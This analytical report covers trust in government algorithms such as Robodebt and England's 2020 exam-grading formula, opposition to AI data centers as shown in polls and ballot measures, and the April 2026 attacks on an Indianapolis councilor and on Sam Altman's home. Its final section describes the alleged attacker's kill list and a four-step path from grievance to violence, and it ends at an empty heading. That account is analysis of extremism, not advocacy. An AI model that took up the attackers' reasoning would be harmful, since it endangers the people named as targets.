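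Successful appeals did not stop the scheme. An appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but the department applied each decision only to the person who had appealed and kept sending the same kind of bill to others. The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) has a section on the tribunal, the lawyers, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner, all of whom might have stopped the scheme but did not.

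The Australian government conceded in court in 2019 that a Robodebt debt based on averaging was unlawful. By then it had demanded money from 526,000 people who did not owe it, according to Eureka Street, and a scheme meant to raise A$1.7 billion instead cost A$565 million. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, by Albanese, quotes the Royal Commission's description of the scheme as "neither fair nor legal". Accountability is still disputed. In 2026 the national anti-corruption commission rejected the Royal Commission's finding against the former prime minister Scott Morrison, holding that he could rely on officials' advice that the scheme was legal. World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet, condemned that decision.

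The Royal Commission also concluded that Robodebt "undermined trust in government and confidence in the social security system", as the Australian Academy of the Humanities reports. This judgement is plausible, but it is based on testimony. No survey seems to have measured trust among debt recipients before and after, or compared them with people who got no bill. Researchers with access to older surveys of benefit recipients might still compare how trust changed among people with irregular and steady incomes, since income averaging rarely produced false debts for people with steady incomes.

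### Exam grades in England

England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical formula to set grades in 2020, after the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic. Schools sent in a predicted grade for each pupil in each subject and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest. For large classes, Ofqual did not use the predicted grades. It took the distribution of the school's grades in the subject over the previous three years, adjusted it for the current pupils' earlier exam results, and assigned grades in rank order. If a tenth of a school's chemistry pupils usually got an A, about two in a class of 20 would get one, unless the class had unusually strong or weak earlier results.

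Ofqual's formula kept national results close to those of earlier years, but a brilliant pupil at a school with poor past results could not get the grade she deserved. For very small classes, Ofqual used teachers' predictions, which tended to be generous. Private schools have more small classes, so their pupils benefited most.

On August 13, about 39% of A-level grades in England came out lower than teachers had predicted. Pupils could not appeal themselves, and schools could appeal only on narrow grounds. After protests, the government abandoned the formula on August 17 and let pupils have their teachers' grades if these were higher. The head of Ofqual and the top civil servant in the education department left their posts within weeks, while the education secretary stayed for another year. There had been warnings in England too. The Royal Statistical Society had offered Ofqual two experts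 in the spring, but the experts would not sign Ofqual's confidentiality agreement.

No survey seems to have compared trust between pupils who were downgraded and those who were not. Ofqual regularly surveys the public and teachers about their confidence in qualifications, but teachers also set the grades in 2021, in place of exams, so a change in confidence could reflect the loss of exams as much as the grading formula.

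England corrected its error in four days, while Australia took over four years and the Netherlands much longer. The difference probably has more to do with the people harmed than with the technology. Pupils all got their results on the same morning, could compare them with their teachers' predictions, and had the support of parents and universities. Benefit claimants got letters one at a time accusing them of owing money, and many must have assumed the mistake was their own.

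### Patients who withhold their data

England's health service has twice tried to collect family doctors' records in a central database for research and planning, and distrust hampered it both times. For the first program, care.data, it sent leaflets to households in January 2014, but many people did not remember getting one. News then broke that an older body had supplied hospital records to actuaries who work for insurers. The health service paused the program that February and closed it in 2016. By then, more than a million people had opted out of sharing their data.

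In May 2021 the health service announced that it would begin a new collection of patient data on July 1. Campaigners and some doctors told patients how to opt out, and more than a million people did so in June. That brought the total to about three million, or roughly 5% of patients. The government postponed the collection indefinitely.

These opt-outs don't measure distrust alone. The deadline and the publicity made people aware of a choice they had always had, and someone can trust her own doctor and still object to a rushed plan. An opt-out count also can't show whether people distrusted the health service, the companies that might use the data, or the government.

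If 5% of patients opt out of sharing their records, the loss matters little as long as they resemble everyone else. But suppose a disease affects 2% of patients who share their data and 4% of those who do not. With 5% opting out, the true rate is 2.1%, and researchers who see only the shared data will estimate 2%. If 30% of patients in one town or ethnic group opt out, the true rate there is 2.6%, but the estimate is still 2%. An AI model trained on such data would underestimate the disease in the group that distrusts the service most, and its errors could give people further reason to distrust it.

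### Experiments on agencies that use AI

Experiments can isolate causes that are hard to separate in the scandals. In the Netherlands, researchers randomly assigned welfare recipients to the ordinary rules or to schemes with fewer conditions and more trust in the recipient. Recipients in these schemes gained trust in their local government, which ran them. The experiment did not involve AI, but it is good evidence that how an agency treats people affects how much they trust it.

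Most research on AI in government is weaker. Only 12% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, across all sectors, were survey experiments. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues ran a survey experiment on policing with 4,200 Americans. People preferred AI use by a local sheriff to AI use by the FBI, but telling them whether the agency had the staff and expertise to use it made no difference. This is worrying because an agency without expertise is more likely to make mistakes.

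Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested transparency in two scenarios, a refused visa and a suspected welfare fraud. Explaining a decision raised trust more than making the algorithm available for inspection, though the effects differed between the scenarios. Bjorn Kleizen and colleagues told people about safeguards for government AI projects, such as human oversight and checks for discrimination, and found little or no effect on trust. People's existing trust in the government predicted their answers much better. Huang and colleagues also cite studies in which trust in local government and political leaders carries over to AI-enabled public services.

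The evidence is mixed on whether human involvement increases trust. Naomi Aoki found that people in Japan trusted AI-guided plans for nursing care more when told that a human would stay involved, but human oversight was among the safeguards that had little effect in Kleizen's experiments. Such an assurance may also mean little in practice, since in the Dutch case a human reviewed the high-risk files but could not see the reasons for the score. None of these experiments varied the company that built the system, so they can't show whether a distrusted developer lowers trust in the agency that hires it.

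### Warning signs

Similar problems have continued since these scandals. In 2025 Australia's Ombudsman found that an automated system had cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers without officials first considering each person's circumstances, which a 2022 law required. Fortune (2024) describes an Amnesty report on a Danish model that uses nationality, among other data, to look for benefit recipients who have secretly moved abroad. About 90% of the cases the model opened turned out not to be fraud. In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

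The following signs come from failures, so they can't show how often agencies with the same features avoid a scandal. They are still useful because an outsider can check most of them before much harm occurs.

- The agency penalizes people before it has checked the facts. A 90% rate of false alarms may be tolerable if each one leads to a quick check of the records, but it is disastrous if payments stop at once, as in the Netherlands.
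- People have to prove their innocence, often without knowing what the agency suspects. A useful test is whether a claimant can find out from the letter which figure is in dispute and where it came from.
- There is no appeal, or appeals change nothing except the individual case. The agency should publish how many people appeal, how many win, and what it changed as a result. A low number of appeals is no comfort if people can't reach anyone.
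- Nobody answers internal warnings. Auditors can ask for every piece of legal advice on the system and for the name of the person who responded. The Dutch authorities may not have learned this lesson: De Kruif, in *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*, reports that a September 2025 memo warned that affected parents were not getting all their documents, and that it never reached Palmen, according to her ministry.
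- The budget depends on finding overpayments. Both the Dutch authority and the Australian government had counted on the money, which made it costly to admit that the debts were false.
- The public does not know which companies are involved. In 2015 a London hospital trust gave DeepMind, Google's AI company, the records of 1.6 million patients, and the data protection regulator later found that it had not properly informed them. Secrecy can also cover the system itself. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a group of investigative journalists, asked dozens of cities for the code behind their welfare-fraud algorithms, and only Rotterdam agreed. The consulting firm Accenture had built Rotterdam's model, according to 1619 Education, and the city handed over the model itself only when it faced possible legal action.

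## How to tell whether distrust is behind political opposition

People who distrust AI companies have a reason to want governments to restrain those companies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* looks for a link between distrust and support for such restraint in the AIMS survey, which asked 1,099 US adults about AI between May and July 2023. Respondents said how much they supported bans on some kinds of advanced AI, such as AI smarter than humans, and public campaigns or regulation to slow AI development.

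The table gives the results in standard deviations. For example, among people alike in the other kinds of trust and in age, income, politics and similar characteristics, those one standard deviation higher in trust in AI companies were 0.27 standard deviations lower in support for slowing AI. The columns marked "with risk" also hold constant how dangerous people think AI is.

| Predictor | Slowing AI | Slowing AI, with risk | Bans | Bans, with risk |
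|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor. Adding it to the model raised the share of variation explained from 28% to 46% for support for slowing AI, and from 20% to 46% for support for bans.

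How much distrust in companies matters depends on how it relates to perceived risk. If people think AI is dangerous because they distrust the companies making it, distrust works partly by raising perceived risk, and −0.27 is the better estimate for slowing AI. If they distrust the companies because they already think AI is dangerous, −0.14 is better. The researchers acknowledge that they could not test causation with these data.

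The result for trust in government is easy to misread. On its own, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05). But people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies (a correlation of 0.50), and people who trust AI companies are less keen on slowing AI (−0.41). The positive link appears only when the analysis compares people with equal trust in companies. With just these two predictors, the coefficient for trust in government is

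[−0.05 − (−0.41 × 0.50)] / (1 − 0.50²) ≈ 0.21

which is close to the 0.23 in the table. So if something raised trust in government and in AI companies together, demand for regulation might hardly change. Two of the three questions in the government measure also ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is a different matter from trusting them. With only the direct question about trust, the coefficient drops from 0.23 to 0.09.

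A poll showing strong demand for regulation is weak evidence of distrust, because people can want regulation without distrusting anyone, as someone who trusts their bank may still want banking laws. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey from February and March 2026 in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. This view was most common among people who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country (83%), but 43% of those who expected a very positive impact also held it.

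### The size of the data center backlash

In the AIMS survey, support for a global ban on data centers large enough to train AI smarter than humans averaged 4.64 on a seven-point scale, slightly above the midpoint. Three years later, Americans were fighting data centers of many kinds. Researchers have measured this backlash better than any other against AI.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 US data center projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 at the end of March, according to Fortune (2026). Legislators proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting one.

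The $130 billion combines delays with cancellations, so a project postponed by a few months counts as much as one that will never be built. An earlier Data Center Watch report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, counted $18 billion worth of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed over two years. If the same split applied to the first quarter of 2026, about $37 billion would have been blocked. The split may well have changed since, but most of the $130 billion is probably delays.

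Disruption fell in the second quarter, to 45 projects worth $68 billion, and the number of groups rose only to 843, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The 45 projects still equalled more than half the number of large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. The number of projects shows the trend better than their value does, because one giant project can dominate a quarter's total value. Project Jupiter, which Oracle and OpenAI are building in New Mexico, would cost $165 billion, according to Levy's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (2026).

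Data centers are also delayed for reasons other than opposition. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) argues that aging power grids and slow grid connections threaten construction far more than local opponents do. If a project faces a lawsuit while it is already waiting for a grid connection, the opponents may not have added to the delay. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, and sells its detailed reports, so it benefits if opposition looks important.

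### What voters decided in November 2026

On November 3, voters favored limiting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures against data centers, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 measures in favor of data centers. Two of the approved measures and seven of the rejected ones were non-binding. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

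These votes are better evidence of opposition than poll answers, because most had legal consequences. But the 41 places are not a representative sample of the country, because measures reach the ballot mainly where people are already arguing about data centers, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Opposition in Ohio doesn't seem to be limited to unusually hostile towns, though. In a Bowling Green State University poll from October, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

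The wording of the measures offers some clues about why people voted as they did, which the vote totals don't show. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs over 500,000 gallons of water daily, whether or not it involves AI. That looks like a response to heavy local use of land, power and water. Perry, Ohio, requires developers of very large data centers to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. A guarantee is most useful to people who doubt that a developer will keep its promises, so this measure fits distrust better. The bans are harder to interpret, because a limit on electricity use is also a practical way to keep out AI data centers in particular.

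The effect on contests between candidates is less clear. Sherrod Brown, who won Ohio's Senate race, called his opponent "the face of data centers", and several incoming governors had called for a pause in construction. But Democrats gained a net 262 state legislative seats nationally, so many Democrats who opposed data centers would probably have won anyway. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) found limited evidence that the issue consistently decides elections.

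### Why polls range from 34% to 71% opposed

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) found that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area in March 2026. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey conducted during the same weeks found 49%. The main reason for the gap is probably that Gallup offered no neutral answer, while 30% of Annenberg's respondents chose one. Among people who took a side, opposition was nearly the same in both surveys, at 72% in Gallup's and 70% in Annenberg's.

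Survey results also depend on timing. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition had risen to 61% when the center asked its question again in June and July. Since the wording was the same, this is good evidence of a real change.

Most of the other polls come from organizations with an interest in the subject. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* covers a poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI labs. *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* presents a poll released in August by ITIF, a think tank that favors building data centers, and the polling firm Public First. Stan's *Americans oppose AI data centres more than any building* (2026) reports a poll by the property company Redfin. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety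 Guardrails are Attached* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. *Data Center Opinion Project* presents the first survey by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, which regards data centers as vital to national security.

| Run or paid for by | When in 2026 | Sample | What it asked about | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milltown Partners (Axios) | May 10–20 | 6,872 registered voters | A data center near your home | 34% |
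| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb. 17–March 20 | 1,330 adult citizens | New data centers in your area | 49% |
| Redfin (Stan) | July | Americans | An AI data center nearby | 53% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11 | 1,007 likely voters | A data center in your community with no AI-specific rules | 57% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | New data centers in your area | 61% |
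| National Security Institute | Summer | About 3,200 adults | A data center in your local area | 65% |
| Gallup | March 2–18 | US adults | An AI data center in your area | 71% |

Neither timing nor neutral answers can explain Milltown's 34% opposition. Another 38% were in support, so only 47% of those who took a side were opposed, compared with 70% in Annenberg's spring survey and 81% in its summer one. Milltown recruited registered voters from online panels and deliberately interviewed extra people in five states with data center projects. Its margin of error is 3 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 1,070 people, so the poll is much less precise than its size suggests. Even so, the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The most likely remaining causes are the panel, the exact wording and whatever respondents read before the question.

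The lowest figure in the table therefore comes from a firm with clients in the industry. That is a reason to ask Milltown for its full questionnaire, but it doesn't prove that Milltown slanted the results.

Journalists sometimes report differences in poll wording as a trend. Tom's Hardware's *70% of Americans oppose data centers near their homes* called Gallup's result a massive jump from the 47% opposed in late 2025, but the 47% came from a different poll. Much of the jump could be because Gallup didn't offer a neutral answer.

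Questions about bans measure something different from opposition to a local project. In Milltown's poll, 49% supported a moratorium on new data centers, 15 points more than opposed a data center near their home. Some supporters may want to give officials time to write rules. Others may not have thought through what a ban means. Researchers at Caltech found that some respondents did not understand that a national ban would stop a data center in their own county. To estimate how many people would fight a project, a survey should describe that project and ask about it.

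### Are people judging the building or the AI industry?

The best-known evidence that distrust is behind opposition comes from the National Security Institute. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes a randomized survey experiment that compared data centers with distribution warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. People opposed data centers even more than nuclear plants. Distrust of developers, large technology companies and the federal government explained their opposition, but how close the facility would be did not. *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (National Security Institute, 2026) concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities but treat a proposed data center as a chance to judge the AI industry. Maura Austin, one of the researchers, thinks people are "channeling that resistance into data centers" (Kutner, 2026, *UVA study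 says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*).

The ranking is believable. In Gallup's March survey, which used parallel wording for the two facilities, 53% opposed a local nuclear plant and 71% opposed a data center. The Virginia experiment should also be large enough. The institute's four studies gathered more than 7,300 responses, including about 3,200 from its first survey and 1,991 from one in July. That leaves roughly 2,100 for the facility comparison, or about 530 per facility if the groups were equal. Groups of that size are enough to detect differences of about 9 points, half the 18-point gap that Gallup found.

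The explanation is less certain than the ranking, because the researchers randomized the type of facility but not people's trust in its developer. The experiment can show that calling a building a data center makes people more hostile to it, but not that distrust is the reason. Someone who opposes a data center because of its water use may then say she distrusts its developer, just as people who disliked genetically modified food tended to think badly of its regulators.

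The Virginia respondents also expected data centers to bring fewer local jobs and benefits than warehouses. A person who wants jobs can object to a data center for that reason even if she trusts every company involved, so this part of the result does reflect views about data centers themselves.

Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed a Harvard poll on data centers, concludes instead that people judge them as they judge other industrial projects, by weighing benefits against burdens. In November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about four kinds of large project in their area. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) converts their answers to a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). E-commerce warehouses scored 0.61, car factories 0.57, data centers 0.51 and petrochemical facilities 0.37.

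Ansolabehere then compared how strongly different beliefs predicted support for a data center. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support it than people who thought it would raise them. Accounting for beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life cut that difference by about half. Beliefs about the community's quality of life predicted support nearly three times as strongly as any other belief.

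This does not rule out distrust. "Quality of life" is so broad that answers about it may mostly repeat people's answers about support, since hardly anyone backs a project that they think will make their town a worse place to live. Those answers could also reflect distrust, because a person who thinks technology companies will ignore noise complaints has good reason to expect life near the project to get worse. The published results contain no measure of trust in AI companies, so the analysis could not detect its effect.

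Both studies may have been accurate when they were conducted. In late 2025, nearly two-thirds of Ansolabehere's respondents expected a data center to create long-term jobs. If the Virginia result shows that fewer people had come to expect those jobs, and doesn't just reflect different questions, people could have turned against data centers through the same weighing of costs and benefits that he describes. The results also depend on what data centers are compared with, since they look ordinary beside a petrochemical plant but uniquely unpopular beside a warehouse and a nuclear plant.

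### Opposition rose while views of AI did not

If people oppose data centers because they dislike AI, opposition should grow when views of AI get worse. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in the four months between Annenberg's two surveys, nearly five times the standard error implied by the surveys' margins of error. Over the same period, the share of people who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. Pew's measure of concern about AI has also barely moved since 2023.

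So a growing dislike of AI probably did not cause the rise. Beliefs about data centers themselves are a more likely cause. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that more Americans said in September than in January that data centers are bad for the environment and home energy costs. News coverage, election campaigns and actual projects could all have contributed.

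Distrust could still have contributed to the opposition without increasing. Suppose a third of Americans have long distrusted AI companies but never connected the companies with data centers. When a campaign makes the connection, their distrust turns into opposition, but their answers to a question about AI's impact stay the same. That question also doesn't measure trust in companies. To test this explanation, researchers would have to interview the same people repeatedly and see whether those who distrusted AI companies at the start were the ones who later turned against data centers.

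Annenberg also compared people by how much they use AI. Among those who had not used it in the past month, 54% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet 64% of nonusers and 60% of heavy users opposed local data centers. This suggests that opposition to data centers does not come only from negative views of AI.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. If people with a negative view of AI were 30 percentage points more likely to oppose a data center, the 25-point difference in views between nonusers and heavy users would produce only a 7.5-point difference in opposition. The Annenberg survey found a 4-point difference, with a 95% interval of about −5 to 13 for groups of this size. The result is therefore consistent with either a moderate link or none. Heavy users may also like the technology but distrust the companies, in which case their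 opposition would reflect that distrust more than their view of AI.

The groups that trust companies least tend to be the most opposed to local data centers. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed them, as did 70% of adults under 30 and 57% of those 65 and over. Democrats and young adults also trust AI companies or businesses less in the Pew and Gallup surveys. But they may worry more about the environment too, so either distrust or environmental concern could explain the pattern.

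A wider suspicion of elites could cause both distrust of AI companies and opposition to their data centers. In Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), prepared for the climate campaign America Is All In, 64% of Americans said the country is rigged for the elite. AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in importance, although it was rising faster than any other. If this suspicion is the main cause, an AI company that became more trustworthy might win over few opponents, because they would object to any rich outside company that got a tax break.

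### Power bills, water and noise

Opponents of data centers mostly talk about local harms. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a count covering hundreds of local government meetings, in which 90% of public comments about data centers were negative and the main concerns were water and power. Opponents also commonly complain about noise from cooling systems and generators, the loss of farmland, and lower property values.

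People who speak at meetings are not typical residents, and they choose their arguments for the audience. A zoning board can act on a complaint about noise, but it can hardly refuse a permit because someone dislikes OpenAI's chief executive. Speakers who distrust AI companies therefore have a reason to talk about noise or water instead, so a count of the comments that mention distrust probably understates it.

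But some of the conflicts are plainly about resources. In drought-stricken New Mexico, Levy reports, farmers and ranchers fear for their water rights because Project Jupiter would need millions of gallons. An environmental group has challenged the state's permits for the project's wells. Building unions, whose members get work from data centers, often send people to defend projects at town meetings. Opinion closely matches who stands to lose water or gain work, which would be odd if trust in technology companies were all that mattered.

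Where people live seems to matter less in national surveys. An April Pew poll cited by Axios found that living near an existing or planned data center makes little difference to people's views. In Milltown's poll, only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home, which Axios takes as a sign that data centers have become a stand-in for anger about AI. But without the figure for supporters, the 8% doesn't show whether proximity matters. If only 2% of supporters knew of one nearby, for example, knowing of one would be associated with much more opposition. People can also reasonably object to a data center before it is built.

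Interest and distrust are hardest to separate when the concern is power bills. In Ansolabehere's poll, 66% expected a data center to raise electricity prices. Developers can promise to pay for the power lines and plants they need, so whether a resident expects a higher bill depends partly on whether she believes them. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in Fortune, said of the cost of such improvements, "It doesn’t go to the developer." If a broken promise would cost a household $20 a month, the expected loss is $2 a month for a resident who thinks there is a 10% chance of this and $12 for one who thinks the chance is 60%.

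Holding fear of higher bills constant would then remove much of the effect of distrust, for the same reason that holding perceived risk constant shrinks the coefficient for trust in AI companies in the AIMS survey. But an analyst who ignored that fear would attribute to distrust objections that have nothing to do with it. Reporting both estimates is more honest than choosing one.

Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether distrust is behind opposition to a data center. Data Center Watch notes complaints about undisclosed project terms and nondisclosure agreements, and some states have restricted such agreements. A resident who can't find out how much water a project will use has to guess, and her guess will depend on what she thinks of the developer and the officials who signed the agreement.

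### How to separate distrust from local costs

A better experiment would keep the building the same and vary its owner, its purpose and whether anyone can enforce the owner's promises. Researchers could tell randomly chosen groups that a data center belongs to an AI company, a bank or a hospital system, while keeping its size, water use, power use, noise and jobs the same. If opposition were much higher for the AI company, the difference would have to come from what people think of the owner or of AI. Telling some people that the AI company will use the building only to store photographs would help separate the two.

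In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% wanted to keep a data center out of their community and 21% would allow it if there were no AI-specific rules. With safety guardrails attached, opposition fell to 38%. Rules on AI safety do nothing about noise or water, so the drop suggests that part of the opposition is about AI. However, "guardrails" is an appealing word, and people might become more favorable after hearing of any benefit or safeguard. The institute also campaigns for such rules. The poll would be more convincing if it had asked another group about a data center with an equally appealing rule on water.

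The most direct test of distrust is to vary only how believable a promise is. Suppose that researchers give three groups the same description of a data center, with these additions:

- no promise about electricity bills;
- a promise from the developer that bills will not rise;
- the same promise, backed by money that the town can take if bills do rise.

If opposition is 60% with no promise, 55% with the bare promise and 40% with the guarantee, then the 15-point gap between the bare promise and the guarantee comes mostly from doubt that the developer will keep its word. The 40% who still object have other reasons, which may include other kinds of distrust. Before any design effect, detecting a fall from 55% to 40% takes about 170 people per group, while detecting a fall from 60% to 55% takes about 1,500.

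The guarantee must not pay anyone more than a broken promise would cost them, or the experiment will measure the appeal of money. Payments and local benefits are a separate way to reduce opposition. To follow up the results, researchers should also record who attends meetings in places where real projects are under way.

### Did the industry's campaign money backfire?

People and firms with a stake in AI also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes the network around Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). Its major donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. The network spent millions on races from South Carolina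 to Arizona, and its affiliate Build American AI was especially active in Ohio.

Ruddock argues in an opinion piece that the industry's biggest bets fell flat, which is different from backfiring. Spending falls flat if the candidates it supports do no better than they would have without it, and backfires if they do worse. A list of wins and losses can't establish either, because super PACs choose their races. A super PAC can build an impressive record by backing safe candidates without changing a vote, or lose half its races and still have helped its candidates if it concentrated on close ones.

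The most cited example of a possible backfire is the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. In 2025, the super PAC Leading the Future announced that it would oppose Alex Bores, a candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act on AI safety as a state legislator. Bores used the attack in his own campaign as evidence that the industry feared him. The super PAC may have helped him by giving a little-known candidate publicity and an unpopular enemy, but negative advertising can also lose a candidate votes even while it makes him famous. The result of a single primary can't show which effect was larger, since nobody knows how many votes Bores would have received if the industry had ignored him, and voters had many other reasons to choose between the candidates.

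To test whether the AI industry's political spending backfires, a campaign could show the same advertisement to randomly chosen voters, name the AI industry as the funder for only half of them, and ask everyone how they intend to vote. If naming the industry lowers support for the candidate it favors, that would be evidence of a backfire. A third group should see another industry named, such as pharmaceuticals, because voters may resent any large corporate donor. Detecting a 2-point change in a close race would take about 9,800 people per group.

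## How to assess the risk of violence and unrest

Opposition to AI threatens social stability when people give up on settling disputes over AI through votes, courts and permits. Two attacks in the United States in one week of April 2026 raised the question of whether some people already have.

### The April 2026 attacks

Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city-county councilor, told Mirror Indy that someone fired 13 rounds at his home at about 12:45 a.m. on April 6, while he and his eight-year-old son were inside. Nobody was hurt. A note on the doorstep read "No Data Centers." Gibson had supported a data center in a historic neighborhood and still did after the shooting, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026). The neighborhood group that opposed the project condemned the attack. Police called it "an isolated, targeted incident" but had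 no suspect when CBS News covered it that week, so the note was the only public evidence of a motive.

On April 10, a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) summarizes the federal complaint against Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Prosecutors allege that he came to kill Altman, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. They also say he carried a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. He faces up to 20 years in prison on one federal charge and 10 on the other. In state court, he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, which could bring a life sentence (Newsday, 2026).

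These are still allegations. Moreno-Gama's public defender says he was suffering from acute psychosis, and in July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Police also considered whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, which is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

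Two days after the firebomb, two people allegedly shot at Altman's house from a car. It is unclear whether they were targeting him (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*), so it would be premature to count the shooting as an attack on AI without evidence of a motive.

### From grievance to violence

The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) describes a theory of how AI could create the conditions for political violence. The path has four steps:

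1. *Grievance.* People suffer a harm from AI or expect one, such as a lost job, a higher power bill or human extinction.
2. *Blame.* They hold a particular person or group responsible. AI complicates this, because developers, deployers and automated systems each make part of a decision and nobody clearly made the harmful one. The theory calls this the accountability gap and predicts that people will blame whoever is visible, such as a chief executive or a local official.
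3. *Loss of faith in lawful remedies.* They conclude that elections, courts and regulators will not help, or will act too late.
4. *Ideology.* They come across ideas that justify violence, or reason their way to them alone.

Very few people take all four steps. Under the theory, grievance is necessary but far from sufficient for this kind of violence. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* does not predict how often attacks will happen.

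Distrust of companies matters mainly at the second step. Someone who expects AI companies to act badly will more readily blame them for a layoff or a power bill. Distrust of government matters at the third step. Someone who distrusts OpenAI but trusts Congress and the courts has an obvious lawful option, which is to demand regulation. In the AIMS survey, among people who trusted AI companies equally, those who trusted government more were also more supportive of slowing AI. So distrust of companies should mostly lead to lawful opposition unless people distrust the government too. People can also direct their anger mainly at elected officials instead of the companies, as The Soufan Center finds they do in Spain's Aragon region, where American companies are building data centers.

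But many people lack confidence in both companies and the government when it comes to AI. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly, and roughly two-thirds had little or none in the government to regulate it. At least a quarter of US adults, or more than 60 million people, must therefore be in both groups. Only a handful of people have faced charges for attacks over AI, so even lacking confidence in both does almost nothing to predict who will become violent.

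### Do the April attacks fit the theory?

Moreno-Gama allegedly feared that AI would wipe out humanity. A person could hold that fear without distrusting what companies say, since several AI executives have themselves warned of extinction. He had joined a group that wants to pause AI development, and the group has distanced itself from the attack. The Soufan Center describes his online posts as moving from an interest in AI safety to support for martyrdom. His lawyer says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures. If both accounts are right, he may have lost faith in lawful remedies, as the third step requires. Psychosis could also explain the change, alone or together with that loss of faith.

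The note in Indianapolis was about data centers. Whoever left it may have distrusted the developer or the council, or just not wanted a data center nearby. The Counter Extremism Project points out that two incidents do not establish a unified movement, and these two have little in common beyond a connection to AI.

Both victims were visible people, which is consistent with the accountability gap but only weak evidence for it, because almost any attacker has to choose someone he can identify and find.

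The third step probably works differently for the two grievances. Residents who oppose a data center can often stop it by voting, as many did in November 2026. A person who expects extinction within a few years can't prevent it by voting locally and may think national laws will come too late. Responsive local government might therefore reduce the risk of another attack like the one in Indianapolis but do little to prevent one like the attack in San Francisco.

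Conflict over data centers is also straining local government. Gliha and Freeman (2026) report in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* that officials have faced threats and that police have arrested residents at public meetings. These problems could make each other worse. Officials who feel threatened may restrict meetings, and residents who see a neighbor arrested may decide that officials never intended to listen.

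### Counting attacks

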